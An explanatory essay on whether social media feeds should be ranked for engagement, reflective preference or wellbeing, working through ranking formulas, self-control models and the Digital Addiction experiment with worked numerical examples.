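# Should feeds rank for what users click, what they want on reflection, or their wellbeing?

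## Three things a feed can be ranked for

A social media feed is the stream of posts or videos that a platform selects and orders for one user. The platform does this with a recommender system, a program that picks items for people who have not typed in a search. There are far more posts than anyone will read, so the order largely determines what a user sees.

To order posts, a platform needs a ranking target, which is a quantity it wants the ordering to increase. Most large platforms rank mainly for predicted engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues reported this in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), after a workshop with staff from seven platforms. A platform could also rank for what its users would want if they thought about it, or for how well their lives go.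 The three targets often lead to similar rankings, since people click on plenty of things they are glad to have seen, but choosing a target is difficult when the rankings differ.

### How a platform ranks a feed

Ranking a feed takes four steps: gather candidate posts, predict how the user will respond to each, combine the predictions into one score, and sort by the score. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public explanation updated in June 2026, describes these steps for short videos. The system collects videos from accounts the user follows and videos similar to those the user has recently watched or liked. A lightweight model cuts these to between 10 and 100. Further models estimate how long the user will watch each video, whether they will like it, whether they will watch more videos afterward, and whether they will hide it or ask to see less like it. The system combines these estimates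 into a score for each video and puts the highest-scoring one first.

The combining step is simple arithmetic. X, which has published code for its "For You" feed, predicts 15 actions for every candidate post and adds them up:

score = Σ (weight × P(action))

Here P(action) is the predicted chance that this user takes that action on this post, and the weight is how much that action counts toward the post's score. Likes, replies and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. X also lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, so one account does not fill the screen.

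Suppose, with invented weights, that a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −50. Post A has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. Post B has a 5% chance of a like, 3% of a reply and 0.2% of a report, so it scores 0.05 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.25. B ranks higher because the user is three times as likely to reply to it, even though they are half as likely to like it and twice as likely to report it.

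So a lot depends on the weights, which outsiders rarely know. The trade publication PPC Land noted that the documentation for X's January 2026 code release left them out. The 2023 release did include some. A reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a like counted half as much as a retweet, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University.

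The predicted response in the formula can be something other than a click, so the same system can rank for quite different targets. A platform can ask a small sample of users a survey question, train a model on the answers, and add the predicted answer to the score as another term. Meta already does some of this. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote that the company combines predictions of behaviour with predictions from surveys because "no single prediction is a perfect gauge" of a post's value to someone (Clegg, in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram*).

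### Revealed preference, reflective preference and wellbeing

The first target is **revealed preference**, which is what an observer infers a user wants from what the user does. The evidence for it is engagement, which *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) defines as behaviour in the normal course of using a platform that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. People may be wrong about that correlation. For example, watching a quarrel to the end reveals a preference for quarrels only if it is a sign that the user wanted to watch one.

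The second is **reflective preference**: what a user would want after considering their goals, their values and how they wish to spend their time. It differs from **stated preference**, which is what a user says when asked. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a study of a tool for adjusting YouTube's short-video feed, separates the two because people often cannot produce a reflective preference on demand. They may have competing goals that they have never worked through, and they form a view only by going back over what they have been watching. A tap on "show me more of this" two seconds after a video ends is a stated preference, but it may involve hardly more reflection than a click. Answers also shift with the wording of the question, and some people give the answer that makes them look good. Stated preference is therefore imperfect evidence of reflective preference, though it is usually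 the best a platform has.

The third target is **measured wellbeing**, which is how well a user's life is going according to a survey scale or other outcome measure, regardless of what the user prefers to see. On such scales, people rate how much they agree with statements like "The conditions of my life are ..." Stray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little consensus on how to define wellbeing. Possible definitions range from momentary pleasure to health, friendships and a sense of purpose.

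Wanting something on reflection and being better off for it are different things. Someone might decide after careful thought to follow a war closely, out of a sense of duty, and sleep badly as a result. They have made no mistake that more reflection would correct. A feed ranked for their reflective preference would show the war, but one ranked for their sleep would not. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) treats stated preferences as a stand-in for what people would choose after careful thought, and links them to informed desire, a person's interests and what is morally right. That shorthand is workable when the alternative is clicks, but too coarse for choosing a target, because the war reader's interests and informed desires require different feeds.

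Jonathan Stray, Luke Thorburn and Pri Bengani drew these distinctions in a March 2022 essay. Its thesis, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's notice *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), is that watching someone's choices cannot tell us what they want or what is best for them. What people choose can differ from what they want, which can in turn differ from what is good for them. Stray and colleagues list several causes of the first difference, including cognitive biases, missing information and lowered expectations. For example, a feed's users never see the posts that the ranking left out, and someone who has stopped hoping for anything better will still scroll through what is there.

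Economists have studied the same problem for longer. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) contrasts revealed preferences with normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. Sometimes the two coincide. When a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, the ice cream parlour should serve chocolate. But when a worker puts all their retirement savings into their employer's shares, the choice may mostly reveal confusion about risk. The paper gives five warning signs that a choice is a poor guide to interests: the person chose passively, the decision was complex, they had little experience of its results, someone was marketing to them, or the costs and benefits fell at different times.

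Passive choices can depend heavily on the default. At four companies that changed their retirement plans from opt-in to automatic enrolment, the share of workers enrolled six months after hiring rose from 25–43% to 86–96%. It is hard to believe that so many workers' interests changed with the default.

Feeds show some of the five signs more than others. Regular users have seen thousands of posts and know what they are like, which is one reason to trust their behaviour, and picking a video is not complex. But autoplay makes watching the default, and creators design thumbnails and headlines to attract clicks. Users also enjoy one more video right away but don't feel the tiredness until the next day.

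None of this is a settled theory that a platform could adopt. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that research on recommender systems still lacks a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate, and that it relies on economic ideas that later work in psychology and philosophy has overturned.

### Four posts in three orders

This example illustrates the disagreement with an imaginary user, four posts and invented numbers. "Engagement" here means any recorded positive action, and the second figure is the chance that the user, if asked, would say "I want more of this."

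| Post | Chance of engagement | Chance of "I want more of this" | Place by engagement | Place by answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political quarrel | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1 | 4 |
| Gossip clip | 0.50 | 0.35 | 2 | 3 |
| Cooking lesson | 0.35 | 0.70 | 3 | 2 |
| Friend's news | 0.30 | 0.85 | 4 | 1 |

The two orders are opposites. This matters because people stop scrolling; if the user always read all four posts, the totals would be the same. Suppose this user reads two posts and leaves. Ranked by engagement, the feed shows the quarrel and the gossip, and the platform can expect 1.10 engagements and 0.55 answers of "I want more." Ranked by the answers, it shows the friend's news and the cooking lesson, and the platform can expect 0.65 engagements and 1.55 answers of "I want more." By ranking for the answers, the platform loses about 40% of the engagement and nearly triples the number of posts the user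 says they want.

Real feeds will seldom be this neat. Many posts score high on both counts or low on both, and how often the two differ has to be measured.

Ranking for wellbeing could produce yet another order. Suppose the friend's news is a run of promotions and beach holidays. The user wants to see it because it comes from a friend, but feels a little worse about their own life each time. Researchers call this upward social comparison, and Stray and colleagues mention it as one proposed link between social media and depression or anxiety. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, makes it central to an account of how feeds could harm adolescents, while granting that the causal effect of social media on mental health is still disputed. Suppose also that the gossip is harmless fun, the cooking lesson leads to some decent dinners, and the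 quarrel leaves the user angry for an hour. Then the order by wellbeing is cooking lesson, gossip clip, friend's news, political quarrel, which matches neither column of the table. The order would be different under other assumptions about the friend, and a platform cannot check those assumptions by watching what the user taps.

### Why platforms began with behaviour

Platforms rank for engagement partly because it is convenient. They have many orders of magnitude more behavioural data than survey answers, and it is easy to collect because people produce it just by using the product, without being interrupted by questions. Clicks arrive within seconds, so a team can judge a change to the ranking after a test of a week or two, whereas a change in someone's life satisfaction may take months to show, if it shows at all. Engagement also tends to suit a business that sells advertising.

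Lerman points out that fast, emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent across people than considered judgements, which makes them easier to predict. A system that learns from whatever it can predict best will therefore learn more about those reactions than about considered judgements.

A better argument than convenience for ranking by behaviour is that people give up time they could spend on something else when they watch a film, but give up almost nothing when they rate it. Todd Yellin, then a vice president at Netflix, argued for behaviour when the company dropped its five-star ratings. He imagined a viewer who would give five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to the latest Adam Sandler film, but would watch the Sandler film ten times as often. "What you do versus what you say you like are different things," he said, as Tubefilter (2017) reported.

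*Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a review of 87 valuation studies, finds that people overstate what they would pay for a good by about a factor of two when they do not actually have to pay. Those studies concern money, so the figure does not carry over to feeds, but the same worry applies. Many people will say they want more serious journalism when saying so does not commit them to reading it. Ranking by behaviour also means the platform does not have to decide what is good for people, which some will see as its main attraction.

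Users seem to spend more time on feeds ranked for engagement. In experiments in 2020 that moved some users to a mostly chronological feed, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Cunningham and colleagues, who collect these results, add that the ordinary feeds used much more than engagement predictions, so engagement ranking can't account for the whole difference. More time spent is also weak evidence in favor of engagement ranking, because the dispute is about whether that time is worthwhile.

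Time spent on something is the strongest evidence that a person wants it when the person weighs that time in choosing. Someone who picks a two-hour film from a menu knows roughly how much time they are giving up. Someone on a short-video feed gives up twenty seconds, then another twenty, and may never decide to spend an hour. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Raghavan, 2022) describes inferring what users want from what they do as the basis of engagement ranking. That inference is weaker for short-video feeds than for films, and weaker still if the user is in conflict with themselves, as in the model Raghavan built with Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan.

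### The decisions, in order

Anyone choosing a ranking target faces roughly these decisions, and the later ones make little sense until the earlier ones are made.

1. **What counts as success for the user?** It could be what they do, what they would want on reflection, or how their life goes. The chooser also has to say which gives way when they conflict. Data cannot settle this, and Stray and colleagues, who set out in detail how a company can build a value into its product, offer no procedure for deciding which value comes first. They call that a major open problem.
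2. **Where does the target apply?** Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels: the headline goals of a company or team, the goals that a team pursues over six to twelve months against a group of users without its changes, the measures that decide whether a new feature launches, and the terms inside the score. A company can adopt wellbeing as its headline goal and go on scoring posts by predicted clicks.
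3. **What will stand in for it?** This means picking particular behaviours, a survey question or a wellbeing scale, and deciding whom to ask and when. Almost any such measure is a proxy, and it can become a worse one once people know that decisions depend on it.
4. **How much engagement is the platform willing to give up for it?** The weights in the score will answer this question even if nobody has asked it.
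5. **What would show that the change worked?** The chooser should name the outcomes, the length of the test and the result that would lead them to reverse course before they see any results.
6. **Who settles disputes, and when does the choice come up again?** Users, managers and regulators may disagree about the first decision. A feed may also change what its users want, in which case an answer from two years ago describes people with different wants.

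## How longer sessions can leave a user worse off

People sometimes keep watching a feed after they would rather have stopped, so a longer session doesn't always mean they got more out of it, as ranking by engagement assumes. Economists modelled such lapses long before social media, often to explain why people save too little, and a more recent model of feeds builds on their work. In that model, a platform that aims only to make its users happy can still harm them by lengthening their sessions.

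### Four models of self-control

As a graduate student, the economist Richard Thaler put out a large bowl of cashews for guests before dinner. They soon ate half of it, so he took the bowl to the pantry, and everyone thanked him. They were economists, and they wondered why they were glad, since in standard theory an extra option cannot hurt because anyone can turn it down. Thaler tells the story in a lecture published by Chicago Booth, his business school, and he thinks the reason is obviously that they did not trust themselves to stop eating.

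In 1981 Thaler and Hersh Shefrin built a model around this, with two decision-makers inside one person. The doer cares only about pleasure now, while the planner cares about the doer's total pleasure over a lifetime. The planner can set a rule in advance, such as keeping the nuts in the pantry, or can get the doer to hold back through willpower. Thaler compares willpower to guilt, which makes every bite less enjoyable. Because willpower reduces pleasure, the planner limits how much of it to use. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Richard H. Thaler* (2017), the background paper for his Nobel prize, this choice distinguishes the model from earlier ones, which took the degree of self-control as given.

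David Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) treats the conflict as one between the same person at different times. In its model, a person gives today's pleasures a weight of 1, tomorrow's a weight of βδ, the next day's βδ², and so on. δ reflects ordinary patience and reduces the weight a little with each day of delay. β is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of every day except the present, a pattern economists call present bias. β makes no difference when someone compares two future days, because it reduces both equally, but once the earlier day arrives, it reduces only the later one.

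Suppose β is 0.7 and, for simplicity, δ is 1. An extra hour of scrolling gives 10 units of pleasure now and takes away 12 through tiredness tomorrow. Someone deciding a day ahead discounts both equally and refuses, since 10 − 12 is below zero. That evening, the same person discounts only the tiredness, gets 10 − 0.7 × 12 = 1.6, and keeps scrolling, though they have learned nothing new. A platform that goes by what they do that evening will infer that they want the hour, even though they would have turned it down if asked the day before.

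With these numbers, the person plans to leave but then stays if the cost is between 10 and about 14.3. Below that range they would have planned to stay anyway, and above it they leave even in the moment. So present bias makes behaviour misleading only when staying is a moderately bad bargain.

Laibson's consumers foresee their own reversals, so they look for ways to limit their later choices. He suggests this is one reason people hold wealth in pensions and houses, which are hard to spend impulsively. George Akerlof had earlier analysed a special case of the same preferences in which people do not foresee the reversal. Whether users foresee their lapses matters a great deal for feeds.

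In the models so far, temptation matters mainly when people give in to it or take steps to avoid doing so. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, make an unchosen option costly in itself. Their example is someone who would like a vegetarian lunch but knows that a hamburger will look good by noon, and who therefore picks a restaurant without hamburgers. They give each option a commitment value, which is how good it would be if it were the only one available, and a temptation value, which is how strongly it pulls. Then:

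value of a menu = highest (commitment + temptation) − highest temptation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone in bed can sleep (commitment 10, temptation 0) or scroll (commitment 4, temptation 5). They choose the option with the higher total, so they sleep, by 10 to 9. But resisting the phone takes 5 off the value of the evening, leaving it worth 5 to them instead of the 10 it would be worth if the phone were in another room. The platform records no engagement that night, so it has no sign that the app made them worse off. If the temptation to scroll rises to 7, scrolling totals 11, so they scroll and the evening is worth 4.

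*A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) models a person as a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves, each of whom cares only about the current period. The selves agree about what is pleasant now and differ only over the future. At the start of each period, the long-run self can change what the short-run self wants before the short-run self acts, but doing so reduces utility. If each further bit of self-control reduces utility more than the last, the model can account for experiments in which people with something else on their minds found temptation harder to resist.

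Fudenberg and Levine (2012) later showed, in *Timing and Self‐Control*, that the standard version's results depend too heavily on when decisions happen and on whether the modeller adds pauses between them. The problem goes away if the short-run self looks at least a little way ahead. This sensitivity to timing matters when modelling a feed, because the feed's designer chooses how often the user gets a chance to stop.

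These models are more alike than they look. Bénabou and Pycia, in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control*, showed that Gul and Pesendorfer's formula can be rewritten as a struggle between a planner and a doer. But the models can still imply different answers about whether removing a temptation is good for someone. Under present bias, a lock on the app helps the self who made the plan and frustrates the later self who wants to scroll, so Gul and Pesendorfer argue that it is never a clear improvement. In their own model, the person's preferences stay the same all day, so removing an unwanted temptation clearly makes them better off.

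### A session with two decision-makers

Raghavan, Kleinberg and Mullainathan apply the idea of two selves to a feed. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has finished the crisps and refills the bowl. The host means well, but the guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

The platform in their model is equally well-meaning. It wants to maximise its users' utility, meaning how much good the session does them by their own considered standards, but it can observe only how long they stay. The three researchers leave out advertising to show that the problem does not depend on greed. A charity whose browser plug-in re-ranked someone's feed from their past behaviour would face the same problem.

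They call the impulsive decision-maker system 1 and the forward-looking one system 2. The user sees one item after another. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves straight on to the next without considering whether to leave. If it does not, system 2 decides. Four quantities describe the feed and the user:

- **p**, the chance that an item appeals to system 1. The paper calls this moreishness, after food that makes people want one more bite.
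- **q**, the chance after each item that system 2 still wants more. The paper calls this span.
- **v**, the average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants more.
- **W**, the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time one item takes.

A session has a wanted phase and an unwanted phase. The wanted phase lasts until system 2 would choose to stop. The user sees one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so the expected number of items is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). Each item is worth v and takes time worth W, so the phase contributes (v − W)/(1 − q) to the user's utility. Both systems would choose to continue during this phase, so it doesn't matter which one is in control.

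In the unwanted phase, items are worth nothing to system 2, but the user can leave only when system 1 loses interest. There is a chance p that the last wanted item leads straight to another, a chance p² of a second extra item, and so on. The expected number of unwanted items is p + p² + … = p/(1 − p), and each costs the user W. Adding the phases together gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

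expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, based on how the session is likely to go. If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away, and session length and utility are both zero.

If v is 1.5 and W is 1, each wanted item is worth half a unit more than the alternative. With these values, four feeds compare as follows.

| Feed | q | p | Expected length (items) | Expected utility |
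|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Holds system 2's interest longer | 13/14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| As moreish as the user will bear | 0.9 | 5/6 | 15 | 0 |

Suppose the platform runs an A/B test, giving randomly chosen users a new version of the feed and comparing them with everyone else. The average session grows from 10 items to 14. The team might have made the feed more moreish, which cuts the user's benefit by four-fifths, or found posts that stay interesting for longer, which raises the benefit by 40%. Both changes produce the same average, so a larger test would estimate it more precisely but would not show which change the team had made.

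The table also shows why a heavy user might suddenly delete their account. As p rises, sessions lengthen and the platform's measurements improve until p reaches 5/6, where the five unwanted items cancel the gain from the ten wanted ones. Above that, the user quits, and engagement drops from 15 items to none.

### Moving along the content manifold

A real platform can set p, q and v only indirectly, by choosing things it can observe, such as topics, formats and video lengths. Each choice produces some combination of p, q and v. The paper uses the term "content manifold" for the set of combinations that the available content can produce. A platform that ranks for session length moves along this set in whatever direction makes sessions longer, which may leave the user better or worse off.

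In the simplest bad case, the platform can change only moreishness. Proposition 3.1 in the paper states that maximising session length then leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero, as in the last row of the table above. This is because the platform can lengthen the session by raising p a little more as long as utility is above zero, so it stops raising p only when the user is about to leave.

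But what grips people is usually also partly what they enjoy, so the paper's next example lets value rise with moreishness. Here q is still 0.9, W is still 1, and v = 1.5 + 0.4p. The numbers are again invented, but the formulas come from the paper.

| p | v | Expected length (items) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.70 | 11 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 1.80 | 13 | 5 |
| 0.896 | 1.86 | 18.6 | 0 |

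At first, livelier posts benefit both the platform and the user by making sessions slightly longer and better. The user's utility peaks at p = 0.5, when sessions are 11 items long. After that, sessions get longer while utility falls, and by 13 items it is back to its starting level. A platform that maximises session length will continue to 18.6 items, where the user gets nothing from the visit. This is Proposition 3.2, that utility peaks at an intermediate level of moreishness and engagement peaks where utility is zero.

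An intermediate level of moreishness is best for the user only if moreish content is valuable enough. The proof requires the slope, here 0.4, to exceed W(1 − q), here 0.1. Otherwise, the user is best off with no moreishness. So the model supports neither the common view that anything gripping is bad for people nor the view that a little is always good.

Sessions can also be too long without any lapse of self-control. With p at zero throughout, replacing the starting feed (v = 1.5, q = 0.9) with one whose items are less valuable but keep system 2 interested for longer (v = 1.2, q = 0.95) doubles the session from 10 items to 20 and lowers utility from 5 to 4. The paper's example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. The user wants to see every part, but would have been better off with the short version. Raghavan and co-authors prove that, in their model,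 the longest session differs strictly from the best one only if it is more moreish, or has a longer span and lower value.

They also show that ranking by length is nearly harmless when nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has about equal value. Suppose p never exceeds 0.1, average values stay within 0.01 of 1.5, and the feed that is best for the user keeps them for 10 items. Their bound then implies that maximising length leaves the user less than 0.4 units worse off. If values can vary by 0.1 instead, the bound rises to about 2.2, because a small loss on every item adds up over a session. Values this similar are hard to achieve in a general feed, which might include both a friend's wedding and a stranger's prank, but easier within one kind of content. In a poster on the model, Raghavan and co-authors suggest that the most-viewed calculus tutorial might be the best one.

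### Using a small amount of extra data

A platform may need only a few survey answers to find out whether longer sessions leave its users better or worse off. The simplest check is whether past feed changes that lengthened sessions also raised reported satisfaction. If they did, the platform can keep using its behavioural data with more confidence. If satisfaction fell, it should rely less on engagement.

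A platform can also ask people how long they want to spend and compare the answer with how long they do spend. In the model, the difference is p/(1 − p). Someone who wants 10 items and sees 14 has 4 unwanted ones, so p is 0.8. The platform can therefore tell the two 14-item feeds apart with one survey question, as long as people answer it accurately.

Eliminating this regretted time is not a sensible goal, however. A user who never opens the app has none, and in the example where value rose with moreishness, the best feed for the user still included one unwanted item per session on average.

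Another method is to ask people after a session how worthwhile it was and plot their answers against the session's length. By Theorem 5.1 in the paper, when q is larger than p, very long sessions are mostly ones where system 2 stayed interested, so utility eventually rises with length. When p is larger, they are mostly ones where system 1 kept the user going, so utility eventually falls. If utility rises at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but very moreish, and the platform might help users to stop sooner.

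This plot is easy to misread because it compares long and short sessions on one feed, not that feed with a less moreish one. For the feed with q = 0.9 and p = 0.8, the paper's formula gives a utility of 0.5 for one-item sessions, about −0.3 for nine-item sessions and about 4.4 for thirty-item sessions. An analyst who looked mainly at the longest sessions would miss the warning sign, which is the dip in the middle, and conclude that longer is better, even though moreishness has cut users' average utility from 5 to 1.

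If fewer users open the app but those who still do stay longer, a likely explanation is that the feed has become more moreish.

### Autoplay, breaks and menus

The same quantities can describe parts of the interface. Autoplay raises p because the next video starts before system 2 can intervene, so its effect depends on what is playing. If a platform turns autoplay on and people watch much more celebrity gossip but only slightly more educational science, gossip is probably the more moreish of the two. That inference depends on the designer being right about how autoplay works. Someone who is cooking and can't easily reach their phone, for example, may watch more with autoplay on because they want to keep watching.

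An enforced break works in the opposite direction. In the model, it counts as an item that has little value, appeals little to system 1 and does not satisfy system 2's interest. When a platform mixes kinds of item at random, the feed's p, q and v are the weighted averages of theirs (Proposition 3.3). Suppose one item in ten is a break with p = 0, v = 0 and q = 1. On the moreish feed, p falls from 0.8 to 0.72 and the user's utility rises from 1 to about 1.3. On the starting feed, where p was already zero, the same breaks lower utility from 5 to about 3.9, because each one takes as much of the user's time as an ordinary item. A two-second break would do less harm, but adding breaks everywhere will annoy people who had no trouble stopping.

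Breaks also provide evidence about whether users want longer sessions. If many users leave immediately after a break, they had probably been staying against their system 2 preferences. If more people turn on optional break reminders as the platform lengthens sessions, the extra time is probably unwanted.

Some products offer a menu instead of a single stream, as YouTube does when autoplay is off. A longer menu gives system 2 better options, but each extra thumbnail may also tempt system 1. If each thumbnail independently has a 10% chance of tempting system 1, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three thumbnails and 65% with ten. Raghavan and co-authors find that the menu size that maximises engagement tends to be larger than the one that is best for the user. They also find that the reverse can happen, because a user who worries about getting drawn in becomes choosier when the menu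 is longer and may leave sooner.

### Do the assumptions hold for real feeds?

The model treats every item as an independent draw from the same pool, but a ranked feed puts the highest-scoring items first, so later ones should be less gripping. The paper argues that quality hardly changes during a session because the session uses up only a tiny part of the eligible content. That seems reasonable for a large video platform, but it does not account for feeds that respond to what the user has just watched. Facebook's Reels system, for instance, looks for videos similar to recent ones. If one gripping clip leads to more like it, p rises during the session and the unwanted phase lasts longer than the formula implies.

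The model also assumes that system 2 loses interest all at once. In an alternative version, the value of each further item shrinks by a fixed proportion. The user then has a stopping point in mind and leaves at the first opportunity after reaching it. As content becomes more moreish, a wary user moves the stopping point earlier, so session length rises, drops, and then rises again. The general pattern still holds, but engagement no longer climbs steadily until the user quits, and the platform might see some warning first.

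In the model, users' tastes do not change, and no habits carry over from one session to the next. The paper therefore distinguishes moreishness from addiction, since past use changes the value of later use in formal models of addiction. It also cites evidence that habit formation may play a large part in overuse. If watching moreish videos for a month makes them harder to resist the next month, the harm calculated for one session is too low.

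A more serious problem is that the model assumes users foresee their own lapses. They do not need to know p, q and v, but they must accurately judge how much a visit will benefit them, which is why utility never falls below zero. Suppose instead that a user believes p is zero when it is 0.9. They expect a gain of 5, but stay 9 items longer than they wanted and end up at −4. The next day they come back, expecting 5 again. If a platform lengthens sessions for such users, they will not suddenly leave, and nothing in the model limits the harm. Real users presumably fall somewhere between this and perfect foresight. So when the platform can change only moreishness, the result that engagement ranking leaves users with no net benefit is closer to the best outcome than the worst.

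Finally, in the model, only what system 2 values counts as good for the user. Pleasure that only system 1 feels counts for nothing, so the four unwanted items in the 14-item session only waste the user's time. The modellers chose this standard, and the equations cannot show whether it is right. Older two-self models use different ones. Thaler and Shefrin's planner adds up the doer's pleasures, and Fudenberg and Levine's long-run self enjoys the same things in the moment as the short-run selves do. If each unwanted item gave the user half a unit of pleasure that counted, the 14-item session would be worth 3 instead of 1. If each gave a full unit, the user would lose nothing by staying.

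The size of the problem is also an empirical question. Raghavan and co-authors cite experiments that document self-control problems on social media, but they do not estimate p, q or v for any real feed. In their model, longer sessions can go with lower utility even when the platform means well. How often that happens depends largely on how much of their time on a feed people would rather have spent elsewhere.

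## Measuring how much use people would rather avoid

A platform's logs do not show which minutes a user would rather have avoided. To measure this, researchers have to run an experiment that compares how much people use the platform with how much they would choose in advance to use it.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, made this comparison with 1,933 American adults between March and July 2020. They recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram ads that didn't reveal the subject of the study. Everyone installed an Android app that checked every five seconds which app was on the screen. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these combined. They call all of this social media use, although 44 of those minutes were web browsing.

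### A payment and a limit

A random quarter of the participants learned that they would earn $2.50 for every hour they cut, starting three weeks later. During the three weeks of payments, they used the apps 56 minutes a day, or 39%, less than the control group. This shows only that they valued those minutes at less than $2.50 an hour. It isn't evidence of a self-control problem by itself, since people will give up things they enjoy for enough money.

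After the payments stopped, the same people still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. This is evidence of habit formation, in which current use increases later use, so cutting down for a while makes it easier to keep using less.

To measure self-control, the economists gave 60% of participants, again at random, a feature for setting a daily time limit on each app. Changes took effect only the next day, so people set their limits before they were tempted. They weren't paid to use the feature. Even so, 89% set at least one limit that would have cut their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the final three weeks. Someone who is happy using social media heavily has no reason to set such a limit. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

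People also put a price on the limits by choosing between keeping the feature for three more weeks and giving it up for various sums of money. They knew that the researchers would carry out some participants' choices. On average, they would forgo $4.20 to keep the feature, much as Thaler's guests were glad to have the cashews taken away.

In Raghavan and co-authors' model, people foresee their own behaviour perfectly. The study's participants fell a little short of that. Those with neither the payment nor the limits underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the surveys had just reminded them of their recent use. The study estimates that people underestimated their temptation by about a quarter.

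The limits may overstate the problem. The surveys walked people through setting them, and some may have gone along out of politeness or confusion. But politeness tends to wear off, and the limits were still cutting use by 19 minutes a day in the last week, six weeks after the final survey. A bigger reservation is that about half of the time people saved on the apps that tempted them most, 12 minutes a day, went to other apps on the same phone.

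### From 22 minutes to 48

The paper's best-known figure is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. It comes from a model that adds the long-run effect of habit to the effect of the limits tested in the experiment. The limits themselves did not cut any group's use by 48 minutes.

In the model, x is a person's use in a three-week period and s is a stock of habit left by earlier use. The stock changes by the rule

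next period's s = ρ × (s + x)

where ρ is the share that survives from one period to the next. Temptation enters as an extra term, γx, which people count when they choose in the moment but not when they plan ahead. If γ is zero, they do what they planned.

The payment shows how strongly use responds to price. It worked like a charge of $2.50 an hour and cut use by 56 minutes, or about 22 minutes per dollar. In their first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes, as much as a charge of $1.09 an hour would have. The paper's estimate of γ is therefore $1.09 an hour.

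Next comes habit. Of the 56-minute cut, 19 minutes (34%) carried over into the next period, and 12 into the one after. From the pace of this decline, the authors estimate that ρ is about 0.30 and that each minute of habit stock adds 1.15 minutes of use. With steady use, the stock settles at ρ/(1 − ρ), or 0.43, times x. Habit therefore supplies 0.43 × 1.15 = 0.49 of each minute of steady use. If temptation vanished for good, the total cut D would include the direct effect and the habit that fades along with it:

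D = 24.3 + 0.49 × D, so D ≈ 48 minutes

Dividing by 153 gives 31%. The $1.09 drops out of this calculation, so the result depends on how much the limits cut use and how long the effect of the payment lasted.

Several assumptions carry the estimate:

- **Limits remove all temptation and nothing else.** People could usually extend a limit after a wait, and they often did. Without extensions, their limits would have cut earlier use by 53 minutes a day, so some temptation probably remained and 48 may be too low. If the limits also blocked some use that people wanted, it may be too high.
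- **Habit works the same way whether a payment or a limit breaks it.** If so, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks as old habits faded. It shrank slightly instead. The authors acknowledge this tension and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits.
- **People choose as if they were ignoring habit.** The evidence for this is fairly good. Participants correctly predicted that the payment would have lasting effects, but when they knew it was coming they made only 12% of the advance cut that a fully forward-looking person would. Dropping the assumption barely changes the answer.
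- **Use responds to price in a straight line, and habit fades at a constant rate.** The experiment covered too few prices and periods to test either one properly.

The 95% confidence interval for the 48-minute estimate runs from 34 to 75 minutes. In their appendix, Allcott and colleagues also measure temptation in other ways, with estimates from about 43 to 127 minutes. The highest come from assuming that the limits removed only part of the temptation. The 22 minutes is an experimental result, while the 48 is a reasonable extrapolation that could be much too high or much too low.

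### Who overuses, and what it costs them

People vary widely around the average. In their June 2026 policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

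If 42% were content and 89% set a binding limit, at least three in ten were content and still set one. Some of them may have been happy with their phone use overall but not with one app. Others probably set a limit because a survey had suggested it. So setting a limit is weak evidence that a particular person has a serious problem. But the two treatments improved survey outcomes two to three times as much for people who, at the start, wanted to cut down or scored high on an addiction scale as for others.

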